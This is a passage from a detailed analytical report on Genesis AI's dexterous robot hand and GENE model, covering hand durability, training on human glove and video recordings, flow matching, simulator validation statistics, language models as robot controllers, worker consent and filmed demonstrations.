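| *Aero Hand Open* | Opening and closing | More than 400,000 | 50 |
| Honda | All loads | More than 450,000 | 56 |
| Honda | Lifting 5 kg | 24,000 | 3 |

The longest of these tests amounts to less than two months of warehouse work, and the heavy lifting to three days. Lin and colleagues add that collisions, rather than steady use, become the main cause of failure as robot hands are used more, and most cycle tests don't include collisions. Genesis AI has published no comparable figure for its hand, so nobody outside the company can tell how long it would last.

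### The case for simple grippers

*Designing and Teaching Dexterous Robot Hands* (Shaw, 2026) reports that most robots still use two-finger grippers because dexterous hands are expensive and hard to deploy. Grippers also have fewer parts that can fail. If every motor has a 99% chance of surviving a month, independently of the others, a pair of one-motor grippers has a 98% chance of finishing the month with every motor working, compared with 67% for a pair of 20-motor hands (0.99^40). A hand with one dead finger motor may still do some jobs, but GENE would be controlling a hand that no longer matches the human one.

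Grippers can also do more than their shape suggests. Generalist AI records training data for its GEN-1 model with pincer-shaped devices, and the company says the model does a broad range of jobs that used to require human hands (Ars Technica, *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, 2026). Pei also cites a review of 125 papers, which concluded that copying human anatomy does not help with moving an object within the hand.

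The best evidence for complex hands in factories comes from a study by Xiaomi, which makes such a hand and so has an interest in the result. Across 1,827 factory procedures, hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom held objects stably 15 to 38% more often than hands with 6 to 15, and the benefit tailed off above 23. The study didn't include simple grippers. Genesis AI has another reason to want a human-like hand, since using a gripper would discard much of what its glove records.

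Pei expects the market to split between hands with 6 to 12 degrees of freedom for high-volume industrial grasping and hands with 20 to 22 for research, data collection and general-purpose robots. Eno's first intended customers include both kinds of user. A warehouse that only needs boxes moved would gain little from 20 motors in each hand, but a laboratory that wants a robot to work a pipette built for a human thumb might gain a lot.

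## Training the model on human work

For Genesis AI, a human-like hand is worth its extra cost mainly if GENE can learn to use it from recordings of people. The company estimates that manipulation makes up more than 80% of physical labour and that people have recorded almost none of it. It first trains GENE on a broad range of human work, a phase called pre-training, then adapts it with a small amount of robot data.

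### Gloves, head cameras and internet video

Of the company's three sources of human data, the more detailed ones provide less data. When a laboratory technician screws a cap onto a tube, a glove records how far each finger bends and where it presses. But this data is hard to collect in quantity because someone has to supply each technician with a glove and persuade them to wear it.

A head-worn camera is easier to hand out, and it captures the whole scene from the technician's viewpoint. But software has to estimate the finger positions from the images, which is difficult when one hand covers the other. The video also doesn't measure force.

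Internet video is the most plentiful source of data on human work, but the least detailed. A clip may show a technician from across the room, cut away halfway through the job or leave the hands out of the picture. It can still teach a model what the job looks like and the order of its steps.

By May 2026, Genesis AI and its partners had collected more than 200,000 hours of data, or about 100 years of full-time work for one person. The company has not said how many of those hours came from each source, or how many came from robots.

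More than 100 workers around the world were wearing the gloves and headset cameras by November, according to Dina, who cites TechCrunch. A hundred people recording full-time would need about a year to produce 200,000 hours. In May, Genesis AI was still arranging with partners to put the glove into workplaces, so most of the 200,000 hours were probably video.

### Flow matching

GENE generates movements by flow matching, in which a model learns to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps. Genesis AI hasn't published its exact equations, but the most common version works as follows.

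Engineers start with a recorded movement *a*, which is a list of joint positions over a short stretch of time. They draw a list of random numbers *ε* of the same length and mix the two in a proportion *τ* between 0 and 1:

x = (1 − τ)ε + τa

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recording. As τ increases, the mixture moves in a straight line from one to the other, with a constant velocity of a − ε. The model *v* receives the mixture, the value of τ and the context *o* (the camera images, the instruction and so on), and has to predict that velocity. Training adjusts the model to make its average squared error as small as possible:

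Loss = average of ‖v(x, τ, o) − (a − ε)‖²

If one joint's recorded value is 0.6 and the noise is −0.4, the halfway point is 0.1 and the target velocity is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0. If the model predicts 0.8, its squared error is 0.04.

When the robot is working, the model has no recording to match. It starts from fresh noise, predicts a velocity, takes a small step in that direction and repeats. With ten steps, each adds a tenth of the predicted velocity, so a joint that starts at −0.4 with a steady prediction of 1.0 passes through −0.3 and −0.2 and ends at 0.6. In practice the prediction changes between steps, and the model does this for every joint at once.

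Flow matching solves a problem that arises in human data because people do the same job in different ways. If half of them reach around the left of a bottle (−0.6) and half around the right (0.6), a model that predicts the position directly, with the smallest squared error, will predict 0, and the robot will knock the bottle over. In flow matching, noise below zero leads to the left and noise above zero leads to the right, so the robot takes one route or the other.

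### Learning from incomplete recordings

Hardly any recording contains everything a robot needs. Video lacks touch data, and recordings of people lack robot commands. Genesis AI therefore trains GENE on how images, words, hand positions, touch and commands occur together, so that it can fill in whichever is missing, such as a robot's next movement or the touch readings for a video of a person. The company says this works without explicit alignment, which would mean matching each human recording to an equivalent robot one.

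Other laboratories use simpler methods. An Nvidia model receives a learned placeholder wherever a human recording has no robot joint positions. Physical Intelligence leaves gripper commands out of its human data because it is hard to judge from video how far a person's hand is open. Its model learns those commands only from robot data.

A finger pressing a tube with 2 newtons of force looks much the same on video as one pressing with 5, so GENE has to learn the difference from gloves or from robots with touch sensors. The number of glove hours would therefore be a better guide to its likely skill with delicate objects than the 200,000-hour total.

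### Genesis AI's scaling experiments

Genesis AI ran three kinds of experiment to test whether GENE improves with scale. The first was open-loop and measured validation loss, the model's error on recordings excluded from training. The second was a closed-loop test in the company's simulator, and the third used physical robots.

| What changed | Test | Numbers given | Reported trend |
|---|---|---|---|
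| Model size and computing power | Predicting held-back recordings | None | Loss falls, and larger models level off at a lower loss |
| Amount of pre-training data | Zero-shot tasks in simulation | 200 set-ups and over 150 robot-hours per point; 2,700 hours in all | Success rises |
| Amount of pre-training data | Fine-tuning on new tasks with physical robots | About 20–30 minutes of data per task | Models adapt faster, need less data and end up better |

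These numbers all describe the size of the tests. The company reports the results as trends and does not state a success rate in its text. A factory would be interested in a rise from 60% to 90% but not in one from 5% to 15%, and both would count as stronger performance.

The simulated experiment was large enough to detect a real trend. If the 200 set-ups were independent, chance would typically shift a success rate near 50% by only about 3.5 percentage points. The figures imply at most 18 points on the plot (2,700 / 150) and at least 45 minutes of robot time per set-up, so the model probably made many attempts at each one. They don't show whether success in the simulator carries over to physical robots.

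The fine-tuning test is more relevant to customers. Genesis AI left the new tasks out of pre-training, so the robot couldn't just repeat something it had already practised. Half an hour of data would be very little for teaching a robot a new job, if the robot then did it well. But the company doesn't say how many tasks or attempts there were, or how often the robot succeeded.

GENE learned the skills in Genesis AI's May videos from robot data as well as human recordings, so the videos do not show zero-shot performance. For most of the difficult skills, it needed less than an hour of data specific to the skill, or fewer than 200 examples for skills lasting under 20 seconds. The cooking video has more than 20 subtasks, so if each counts as a skill, the whole meal could have required several hours of robot data.

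### Outside studies of human video

The closest public test of this approach comes from Nvidia, an investor in Genesis AI. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of video, mostly from head-worn cameras in homes, shops and workplaces. They then added about 50 hours of people wearing motion-tracking gloves and 4 hours of robots, both doing similar tabletop tasks in front of matching cameras. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on five difficult jobs, usually with 100 teleoperated examples each, and ran it on a physical robot whose hands had 22 degrees of freedom.

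To measure the effect of scale, the researchers compared models pre-trained on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, skipping the middle stage. The robot's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The scoring gave partial credit, so these figures are not success rates. In the tongs task, for example, the robot earned 0.4 just for picking up the tongs.

The model's error in predicting human hand movements fell along an almost perfect curve:

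L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

Here *L* is the validation loss and *D* is the amount of human data. The formula makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours. The researchers define it in hours, but that would make the loss negative at 20,000 hours, which is impossible. With *D* in thousands, the loss falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, or by about 0.002 with each doubling of the data.

This is good evidence for Genesis AI's general idea, because error on human recordings also tracked the robot's actual performance. However, the trend can't continue forever, because the formula reaches zero error at about 3 million hours. The robot's score rose by roughly 0.1 per doubling of hours, and at that pace it would reach its maximum of 1 at about 150,000 to 170,000 hours, less than Genesis AI has already collected. Pei lists the point where performance levels off as an open question, along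 with how much of the gain depends on having a human-like hand.

Two other results from Zheng and colleagues favour Genesis AI's plan. With pre-training on wrist movements alone, the robot held tools too weakly or closed its hand too soon, which suggests that detailed finger data is worth collecting. The researchers also tried teaching new jobs with a single robot demonstration, supported by 100 human ones, for each object. The robot succeeded at folding shirts 88% of the time and at unscrewing bottle caps 55% of the time, while models that had skipped either of the first two training stages failed. These results are impressive for one demonstration, but the success rate with bottles is far too low for a production line.

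Physical Intelligence found a stricter condition for human data to be useful. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) took a model already trained extensively on robot data and fine-tuned it on 14 hours of human video together with robot data from similar tasks. They then tested it on something that appeared only in the human video.

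| Task | Shown only in human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The gains disappeared when the researchers started from a model with little or no robot pre-training. Human data worked nearly as well as data from the same robot in two tasks, but in table clearing it led to a score of 25%, compared with 65% for the robot data.

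This appears to contradict the Nvidia study, in which human data helped a model that had seen only a few hours of robot data. Scale may explain the difference, since Nvidia used about 1,500 times as much human video. The robots' hands probably matter too, because a recording of five fingers can guide a five-fingered robot fairly directly but is little help in deciding when a pincer gripper should close. Generalist AI's pincer-shaped recording devices avoid that problem but don't capture finger movements. Eno's hands make Genesis AI's situation more like Nvidia's, though the company may still need more varied robot data than its phrase "a small amount" suggests.

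An earlier result illustrates how hard zero-shot work was in 2025. In NVIDIA's *Gr00t-N1.5* (2025), a humanoid had a 15% success rate at picking up and placing ten kinds of object that were absent from its pre-training. Further training on human videos that included those objects raised the rate to 55%, though this required filming the new objects first.

### Language models as robot controllers

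All these studies are based on the assumption that a robot needs a model trained on a large amount of physical movement. Results from general language models began to cast doubt on this in September 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected the newly released GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. The model's fifth attempt was a strikingly good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

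Progress since then has been fast. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with physical two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second on Playground's own index of robot benchmarks, ahead of every dedicated robot-control model.

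Language models are better at some robot tasks than others, though. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice runs per task, kept only its notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a toy piano and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But all the models together placed only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

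Calling a large model at every step also slows the robot down. A language model can instead write a program in advance, which the robot then runs without calling the model. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) reports a test of this method with Claude Opus 5.5 and two physical robot arms. The model wrote a program for each of eight tasks, tried it out and revised it. It could also request human demonstrations or run simulations. People could reset the scene for the model's own trials at most ten times per task. The researchers then ran each final program 30 times without further changes.

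The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, or 92.1%. They plugged in a charger every time, removed a bottle cap in 27 of 30 trials and packed bags of bread in 25. The charger program took 2.6 hours to develop. That time isn't directly comparable with the half-hour of data in Genesis AI's fine-tuning test, because the half-hour excludes the time needed to train the model.

*ACE-CaP-0* also includes a small comparison between videos of human hands plugging in the charger and demonstrations in which a person guided the robot's arms. The model's program succeeded in 22 of 30 trials when the model could request the videos, 26 when it could request the guided demonstrations, and 18 when it could get only written advice. The researchers developed only one program under each condition, so the difference between the two kinds of demonstration could easily be due to chance.

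These results weaken the case for collecting 200,000 hours of human work, since the language models managed without a comparable store of movement data. Genesis AI can reply that the programs were slow, taking over two minutes on average to remove a bottle cap, and that few of the tests required several fingers to adjust their grip by touch. The company's May results can't be compared directly with those of the language models because they include no scores on a shared benchmark.

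The two approaches can also work together. *CaPtain* (2026) notes that many language-model agents already leave the physical handling to ready-made components or trained robot models. Genesis AI divided the work similarly in its Rubik's Cube video, where a separate solver chose the moves and GENE carried them out from written instructions. If this arrangement becomes standard, the company's most valuable data will be the fine finger movements and touch that its gloves record. Its general video of people doing everyday tasks will matter less, because language models already contain a great deal of information about how such tasks are done.

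### The workers in the recordings

A technician who wears the glove helps train a machine that may later do the technician's job. Genesis AI describes the tacit knowledge in human hands as the world's "most valuable physical expertise" and wants to collect it from assembly workers, laboratory technicians and kitchen staff. The company also says the technology will bring a new era of human productivity. It does not mention in its press release or its research post of May 2026 how workers give consent, what they earn for recording or whether they can withdraw.

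Consent is simpler when recording is the job itself. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, has launched a platform where gig workers make first-person videos to train robots. The company says its customers include three leading AI laboratories. Workers who sign up know what the videos are for and can turn the work down, though those who badly need the money may feel less free to refuse.

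An employee at one of Genesis AI's partner sites is in a weaker position to refuse being recorded, because the request may come from the person who decides on promotions and dismissals. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, consent is valid only if a person gives it freely, which is hard to establish when an employer asks an employee. An employer can sometimes rely on a legitimate business interest instead, but must then weigh it against the workers' interests and tell them what the data is for. Head-worn cameras also film colleagues who never agreed to take part. The workers are spread around the world, so their legal protection depends on where they live.

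Genesis AI could afford to pay workers for the recordings. A hypothetical bonus of $5 an hour would cost $1 million for 200,000 hours, or 0.2% of the new funding round. But it would not compensate a worker who later lost a job to the robot, and a fair share of the robot's earnings would be hard to calculate because each person supplies a tiny part of the data.

A technician who refuses to record does little to protect anyone's job, because the model can learn the same skill from another technician. Workers would have more influence if they negotiated as a group over pay, retraining and the use of the recordings. French employers with at least 50 staff already have to consult an elected works council before introducing new technology, so employees there can raise these issues before recording starts.

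## Simulated tests and how well they predict real performance

Each time Genesis AI changes GENE's training data or design, it has to test whether the new version of the model works better than the last. A typical evaluation covers hundreds of tasks, with hundreds of attempts at each, according to Genesis AI's *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* (2026). On physical hardware, one evaluation would take a robot and an operator more than 200 hours. In the company's simulator, Genesis World, it takes less than half an hour and requires no robot or operator.

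Robotics & Automation News reports slightly different figures, with about 40,000 attempts taking 166 hours on a robot and 30 minutes on a cluster of graphics processors. That is about 15 seconds per attempt on the robot (166 × 3,600 / 40,000), including any time spent putting the objects back, so most of the tasks must be short. On these figures, the simulator is about 330 times faster, which it could achieve by running 330 simulated robots in parallel at normal speed.

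Simulated tests are also easier to repeat. In a laboratory, a worn robot finger or a different operator can change a model's score. Genesis AI says its simulator gives exactly the same result each time, so a change in score must come from a change in the model or the software. But if the simulator models friction incorrectly, every run will have the same error.

### Inside Genesis World

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a robot behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in reality. Genesis AI released version 1.0 of Genesis World in May 2026 after a year of work to reduce this gap.

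The physics engine has separate methods for rigid objects, cloth, liquids and grains. Contact between objects is the hard part to simulate. Simulators commonly stop objects from passing through each other by adding a repulsion that grows without limit as two surfaces approach, but this makes the equations slow to solve when fingers press tightly on something. Genesis AI's new method instead adjusts the force at each point of contact until no overlap remains. The company reports that its method runs up to 103 times faster than the traditional one in complex scenes.

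A renderer called Nyx draws what the robot's cameras would see. It traces light bouncing around the scene to produce realistic shadows, and its target is 4 milliseconds or less per full-HD image. The third component, Quadrants, is a compiler that translates the simulator's Python code into instructions for graphics processors.

To find the causes of the gap, engineers start a physical robot and its simulated copy from the same position and run them together. They can choose whether the model receives camera images and joint readings from the real robot, the simulated one or a blend of both. If the two robots behave differently only when the images come from Nyx, the engineers know the rendering is causing the difference.

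Genesis AI says its simulator's "reality gap" is 45% smaller than that of the next-best simulator, which it does not name. The figure is based on the Fréchet inception distance, which measures the statistical difference between two sets of images, so it reflects how realistic the simulator's images are and not how accurately it models friction or contact.

### The dispute over speed

The simulator's first release, in December 2024, attracted attention mainly for its speed. The developers claimed it could simulate a robot arm at 43 million steps per second, or 430,000 times faster than real time, which The Decoder repeated in its headline, *Genesis speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430000x faster than reality*.

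An outside blog post then claimed that the simulator was 150 times slower than advertised. The developers confirmed that the original figure came from a static test, in which the arm was not doing a task. They published new benchmarks that included random movements, collisions and grasping, along with the scripts. Including contact matters for manipulation because simulating it takes much of the computing time.

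*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a later independent test, compared seven simulators on one consumer graphics card, using a version of Genesis from before 1.0. Genesis reached 11.1 million steps per second with a robot arm moving at random, more than three times the next-best result. But it reached only about 22,000 with stacks of falling cubes, compared with 472,000 for Nvidia's Isaac Lab.

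The figure of 11.1 million steps per second is the combined total for 131,072 copies of the arm simulated at once. Each step covered 0.01 seconds, so the total was about 111,000 times real time, but each copy advanced about 85 steps per second, slightly slower than real time. The test also left out rendering, which GENE needs because it works from camera images.

Zhang and colleagues also rolled a steel ball down a ramp into 27 small wooden cubes, in reality and in each of the seven simulators, and compared the cubes' positions after five seconds. In Genesis, the cubes were 4.8 cm from their real positions on average, which ranked it fifth. The best simulator was off by 2.5 cm and Isaac Lab by 5.4 cm. Genesis gave identical results in every run, so it could not reproduce any variation among the 16 real trials, which may explain part of its error.

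These results don't cover the contact methods that Genesis AI introduced with version 1.0. By then the company was also claiming that scores in its simulator predict scores on physical robots, which would be more useful than raw speed.

### Keeping simulated data out of training

Genesis AI tests GENE in simulation but does not pre-train it on simulated data. If the simulator made plastic caps slightly less slippery than they really are, a model trained in it could learn to squeeze too lightly, score well in the simulated test and then drop real caps. A model trained only on real recordings cannot learn the simulator's quirks, so a higher score is more likely to mean it has improved in the real world.

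The company could maintain this separation because real data was cheap enough to collect for its needs. It plans to relax the rule by letting models practise in simulation after pre-training. The correlation it has measured may not hold for models trained that way, so it would need to repeat the comparison with physical robots.

### The validation study

Genesis AI checked its simulator with three models of different sizes and designs, called Small, Medium and Large. It chose 14 tasks and ran 200 attempts per task, both on physical robots and in simulation. The company then calculated two measures of agreement:

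- **Pearson correlation:** 0.8996, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7439 to 0.9314.
- **Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):** 0.0166, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0102 to 0.0474.

The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 if they follow a rising line perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. With *R* for real scores, *S* for simulated ones and a bar for an average:

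r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

Here is an invented example with three models, whose average success rates are 65% in reality and 50% in simulation:

| Model | Real success | Simulated success | Real minus average | Simulated minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | −15 | −10 |
| B | 60% | 30% | −5 | −20 |
| C | 85% | 80% | +20 | +30 |

Multiplying the last two columns row by row and adding the results gives 150 + 100 + 600 = 850. The squares add up to 650 for the real scores and 1,400 for the simulated ones. The correlation is therefore 850 / √(650 × 1,400), or 0.89.

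MMRV measures how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each model, it takes the largest gap in real performance between that model and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. It then averages these gaps over all models. In the example, the simulator swaps A and B, which are really 10 points apart, and ranks C correctly, so the MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3, or about 0.067.

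Genesis AI's MMRV of 0.0166 means that each model's worst ranking mistake involved, on average, a gap of less than 2 percentage points in real success rate. That is very good if the models' real success rates differed widely. But if they were all within 3 points of each other, even a useless simulator would have a low MMRV, because no mistake could involve a larger gap. The company's text doesn't give the success rates needed to tell how widely the models differed.

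The study also found that the models' open-loop prediction scores did not reflect the differences in their real performance. Jain, Zhang and colleagues likewise found in *POLARIS* that prediction error was a poor guide to how well robots performed. These results strengthen the case for closed-loop testing, but they also weaken the evidence from GENE's falling validation loss.

### What "89%" means

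Genesis AI summarizes the study by saying that simulated results correlate with real ones "at 89%", and the trade press has repeated the figure. This doesn't mean the simulator is 89% accurate. The invented example has the same correlation, even though its simulator gave model B half its real success rate. If a simulator halved every model's success rate, the correlation would still be 1.

The squared correlation is about 0.81, so a straight line fitted to the simulated scores would account for about 81% of the variation in the real ones. At the lower end of the confidence interval, it would account for 55%.

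If the real success rates typically differ from their average by 20 points, a prediction from the fitted line would typically miss by about 9 points (20 × √(1 − 0.81)), or 13 at the lower end of the interval. That is accurate enough to tell a promising model from a poor one, but not to tell whether each step of a job succeeds 95% or 99% of the time, which a factory may need to know.

Some of the disagreement is due to chance. With 200 attempts, a success rate near 50% has a typical error of about 3.5 points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035), and the difference between two such rates has a typical error of 5 points. But if real success rates vary by 20 points, this noise would lower a perfect simulator's correlation with real results only to about 0.97, so most of the shortfall probably comes from the simulator.

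Simulated scores can also correlate strongly with real ones even when the simulator ranks the models wrongly. Suppose that in real tests model A succeeds at an easy task 90% of the time and a hard one 30% of the time, while model B manages 80% and 20%. A simulator that swaps the two models' scores ranks B above A on both tasks. The correlation across the four pairs of real and simulated scores is still 0.95, because both models score much higher on the easy task in simulation, as they do in reality.

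Genesis AI doesn't say in its text how many pairs of scores it correlated. If it used all 42 combinations of model and task, some of the 0.90 correlation probably reflects differences in task difficulty. If it used only the three models' overall averages, the result is weak evidence, because three pairs of unrelated numbers reach a correlation that high about one time in seven.

### Which robot and which tasks

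The study came out on 27 May 2026, about three weeks before the company unveiled Eno, and doesn't identify the arm or hand it used. Genesis World can simulate Genesis Hand 1.0, two other makers' hands and a gripper. But GENE-26.5 was still running on other hand hardware that month, so the physical tests probably used other hardware too. A simulator tuned to one hand may not predict how another performs, because their motors, friction and delays differ.

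The company also doesn't name the 14 tasks or explain how it chose them from the hundreds in its usual evaluation. The correlation would be more convincing if the engineers had picked the tasks at random and had not used them to tune the simulator. If the tasks mostly involved moving solid objects from place to place, it would be less informative about tasks like screwing a cap onto a tube, which depend much more on friction and small finger movements.

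No outside group appears to have repeated the study. The physics software is open source, so anyone can test it, but repeating the study would also require the three models, the simulated scenes and the same physical set-up. Genesis AI could answer several open questions about the study by publishing its real and simulated scores for each model and task.

### Similar studies

Other groups have compared real and simulated scores, though with different designs:

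| Study | What it compared | Real attempts | Correlation | Simulated training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis AI | 3 models, 14 tasks | 200 per task | 0.90 | None |
| Jain and colleagues | 5 models, 6 scenes | 20 per model in each scene | 0.83 | A small amount |
| *Genie Sim 3.0* | 4 versions of one model, 4 tasks | 50 per version and task | 0.97 | In half the versions |
| *Genie Sim Benchmark* | 22 pairings of robot and task | Same number as in simulation | 0.97 | None |

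*POLARIS* tested models in simulated copies of real scenes, built from short video scans. It correlated the models' simulated and real scores within each scene, so differences in difficulty between scenes could not raise the result. The correlation averaged 0.83 and was at least 0.81 in every scene. But the models first needed brief training on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this, the correlation was too low to rank them reliably. Genesis AI reported a higher correlation without using any simulated data, but it isn't clear that its test was as strict.

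Jain and colleagues also traced most of their sim-to-real gap to differences in the images. When they randomly changed friction and object mass by up to 20%, along with smaller changes to the controller, the correlation stayed at 0.76 or above. This supports Genesis AI's decision to build its own renderer. But their tasks involved a single arm moving rigid objects, and friction probably matters more when several fingers roll or twist something.

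The Chinese robot maker AgiBot develops the simulator Genie Sim. For *Genie Sim 3.0*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of one base model on different amounts of real or simulated data. The current version of the paper gives a squared correlation of 0.94 between simulated and real success rates, equivalent to a correlation of 0.97. An earlier version gave a squared correlation of 0.924. In the published scores, simulated and real success rates differed by 4.6 percentage points on average and by 13 at most. The simulator ranked the four versions correctly in three tasks and tied two of them in the fourth.

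That is a strong result, but the comparison was easier than Genesis AI's in one respect, because a model trained on 1,500 examples will usually beat the same model trained on 500, whereas models with different designs may have strengths that a simulator doesn't capture.

*Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed this up in November with models trained only on real data. Simulated scores ranged from 11 points too low to 8 points too high, with an average error of 4 points. Measuring the physical robots and objects more carefully and adjusting the simulator to match had reduced the average error by 20% across 14 of the 22 pairings. The study included towels and clothing, but it tested only one model per pairing. Its correlation therefore shows that the simulator can identify which jobs are hard, but not whether it can identify the best model. Only one pairing used the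 Wuji hand, a dexterous hand that Genesis World also supports.

Some developers are trying to test robot models without a physics engine. Runway, an AI video company, had eight robot models act inside a video generator, which produced each new camera image in response to the robot's movements. Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, report a correlation of 0.95 between simulated and real scores and an MMRV of 0.033. They tested rankings, not absolute success rates. A video generator needs only a starting image, which saves the work of building each scene, but it can show physically impossible motion. An open-source video model that Jain and colleagues tried often produced false images when the robot touched something, and its MMRV was 0.23.

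Genesis AI plans to combine the two approaches. For now, its physics engine has the advantage that engineers can inspect the forces and trace an error to its cause.

### Changing the lights, the camera and the wording

A model that does well in one tidy laboratory may fail when someone moves a lamp. Genesis AI therefore changes one condition at a time in simulation and measures how much of its normal performance the model keeps. If its success rate falls from 80% to 60%, it has kept 75%. The changes fall into three groups:

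- **Visual:** lighting, background and small shifts of the camera.
- **Behavioural:** where the objects are, how the robot is set up, and combinations of objects and actions that the model has not seen.
- **Semantic:** rephrased instructions, a different order of subtasks and new camera viewpoints.

The company uses the results to decide what data to collect next. If a model fails mainly in dim light, for example, more recordings in dim rooms should help. The company's text includes no scores for GENE on any of these tests and doesn't report checking the simulated losses against a physical robot.

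Yin and colleagues published such scores for π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, on a simulated pick-and-place task:

| Change | Success rate | Share of normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 100% |
| Reworded instruction | 89% | 97% |
| Different lighting | 85% | 92% |
| Delayed control | 76% | 83% |
| Different hand or gripper set-up | 42% | 46% |
| Camera out of position | 39% | 42% |

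The model handled new lighting and wording well but lost more than half its performance when the camera moved. A similar weakness would be serious for Eno, because any camera on its folding tower moves whenever the tower does. The model was also sensitive to a change of hand, so GENE's results on other makers' hands may not carry over to Eno's.

Engineers can find a model's weaknesses by changing one condition at a time, but a customer's building will usually differ from the laboratory in several ways at once. If a model keeps 90% of its performance under each of three changes and the losses multiply, it keeps about 73% (0.9³) under all three together.

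## Filmed demonstrations and their success rates

In May 2026 Genesis AI released videos of GENE-26.5 handling real objects with physical robot hands. Real objects cause problems that a simulator can easily miss, such as an eggshell that cracks unevenly or tape that sticks to a finger. The company considers five kinds of difficulty when choosing tasks: precise placement, timing, the number and variety of contacts, how closely those contacts must be coordinated, and tool use.

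### The tasks

| Video | What the robot does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Makes an omelette in four minutes and more than 20 steps | Length, tools and delicate force |
| Laboratory work | Pipettes liquid into a tube, screws on a 1 cm cap and loads the tube into a centrifuge | Millimetre precision |
| Wire harnessing | Bundles cables, hangs them on stands and wraps them in tape | Soft objects that change shape |
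| Smoothie | Follows instructions in words to make a drink from raw ingredients | Solids, soft items and liquids in one job |
| Straw | Handles a straw and its plastic cover, then flips the straw in one hand | Fragile, see-through objects and finger coordination |
| Rubik's Cube | Solves the cube in the air with two hands | Coordination between hands |
| Grasping | Picks up four objects with one hand and sorts them into bins | Several kinds of grip at once |
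| Piano | Plays excerpts from two pieces | Speed and timing |

The cooking video combines almost all of these difficulties. One hand turns the tomato while the other cuts it, and the robot braces the knife against the chopping board to move the pieces. Three months earlier, Rivière and Denain (2026) had put robot cooking at an early research stage in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI. In one of the best demonstrations they found, people had peeled and cut the ingredients beforehand. Genesis AI's robot did its own cutting, which is a clear advance. But Rivière and Denain also expect a robot cook to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, and a video of one practised meal can't show whether Genesis AI's robot can do that.

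Wire harnessing is probably the demonstration closest to paid factory work. A cable sags and twists as the robot moves it and takes a different shape on every attempt, so an engineer can't program one path in advance.

A separate solver chose the Rubik's Cube moves, which was sensible because ordinary software can already solve the puzzle, and the hard part for a robot is turning one face precisely without dropping the cube. However, the press release describes the task as requiring "high-speed reasoning" and doesn't mention the solver. Genesis AI believes this was the first time a general-purpose two-armed robot had solved a Rubik's Cube, and cites OpenAI's one-handed system of 2019 as the main earlier milestone.

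The piano video is weaker evidence about GENE-26.5, because a separately trained model played the pieces. That model learned by trial and error in simulation, guided by human demonstrations. Genesis AI says in its technical post that it included the piano to test its control system, "and for fun", but its press release lists the piano among the tasks that demonstrate GENE-26.5's performance. Notebookcheck's *Amazing fine motor control* puts the playing at around 130 keystrokes a minute, or about two a second. That is a modest pace for what the press release calls an "ultra-fast" composition, although the number may be the tempo in beats per minute.

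### Autonomy, speed and training

Genesis AI labels every video as autonomous and at 1x speed, meaning that nobody controlled the robot remotely and the footage is not sped up. Some Reddit users doubted that the scenes were genuine, according to Notebookcheck. The company applied the labels itself, but it also volunteered some unflattering success rates, which it would have had little reason to do if it had faked the videos.

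The company estimates that the robot moves at 60 to 70% of a person's speed, according to Notebookcheck, so a person would need a little over two and a half minutes to prepare the meal that took the robot four. That speed is fast for a robot, since Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. At 65% of a person's speed, a robot that made no mistakes would need about 12 hours to do the work a person does in an eight-hour shift.

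A single model with one set of weights performed all the tasks except the piano. This is harder than training a separate model for each task, because learning one skill can make a model worse at another. The model still needed training for each difficult skill. Genesis AI says this took less than an hour of robot data in most cases, while Particle.news' *Genesis AI Debuts GENE-26.5 and Human-Like Hand in Push for Dexterous Robots* (2026) reports under 30 minutes, plus hours of glove recordings.

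The cooking demonstration used several hundred recorded movement sequences, according to Notebookcheck. Three hundred sequences would total one hour if each covered one step of about 12 seconds, or 20 hours if each covered the whole meal. A restaurant could easily record one hour of movement for each new dish, but probably not 20.

### The success rates

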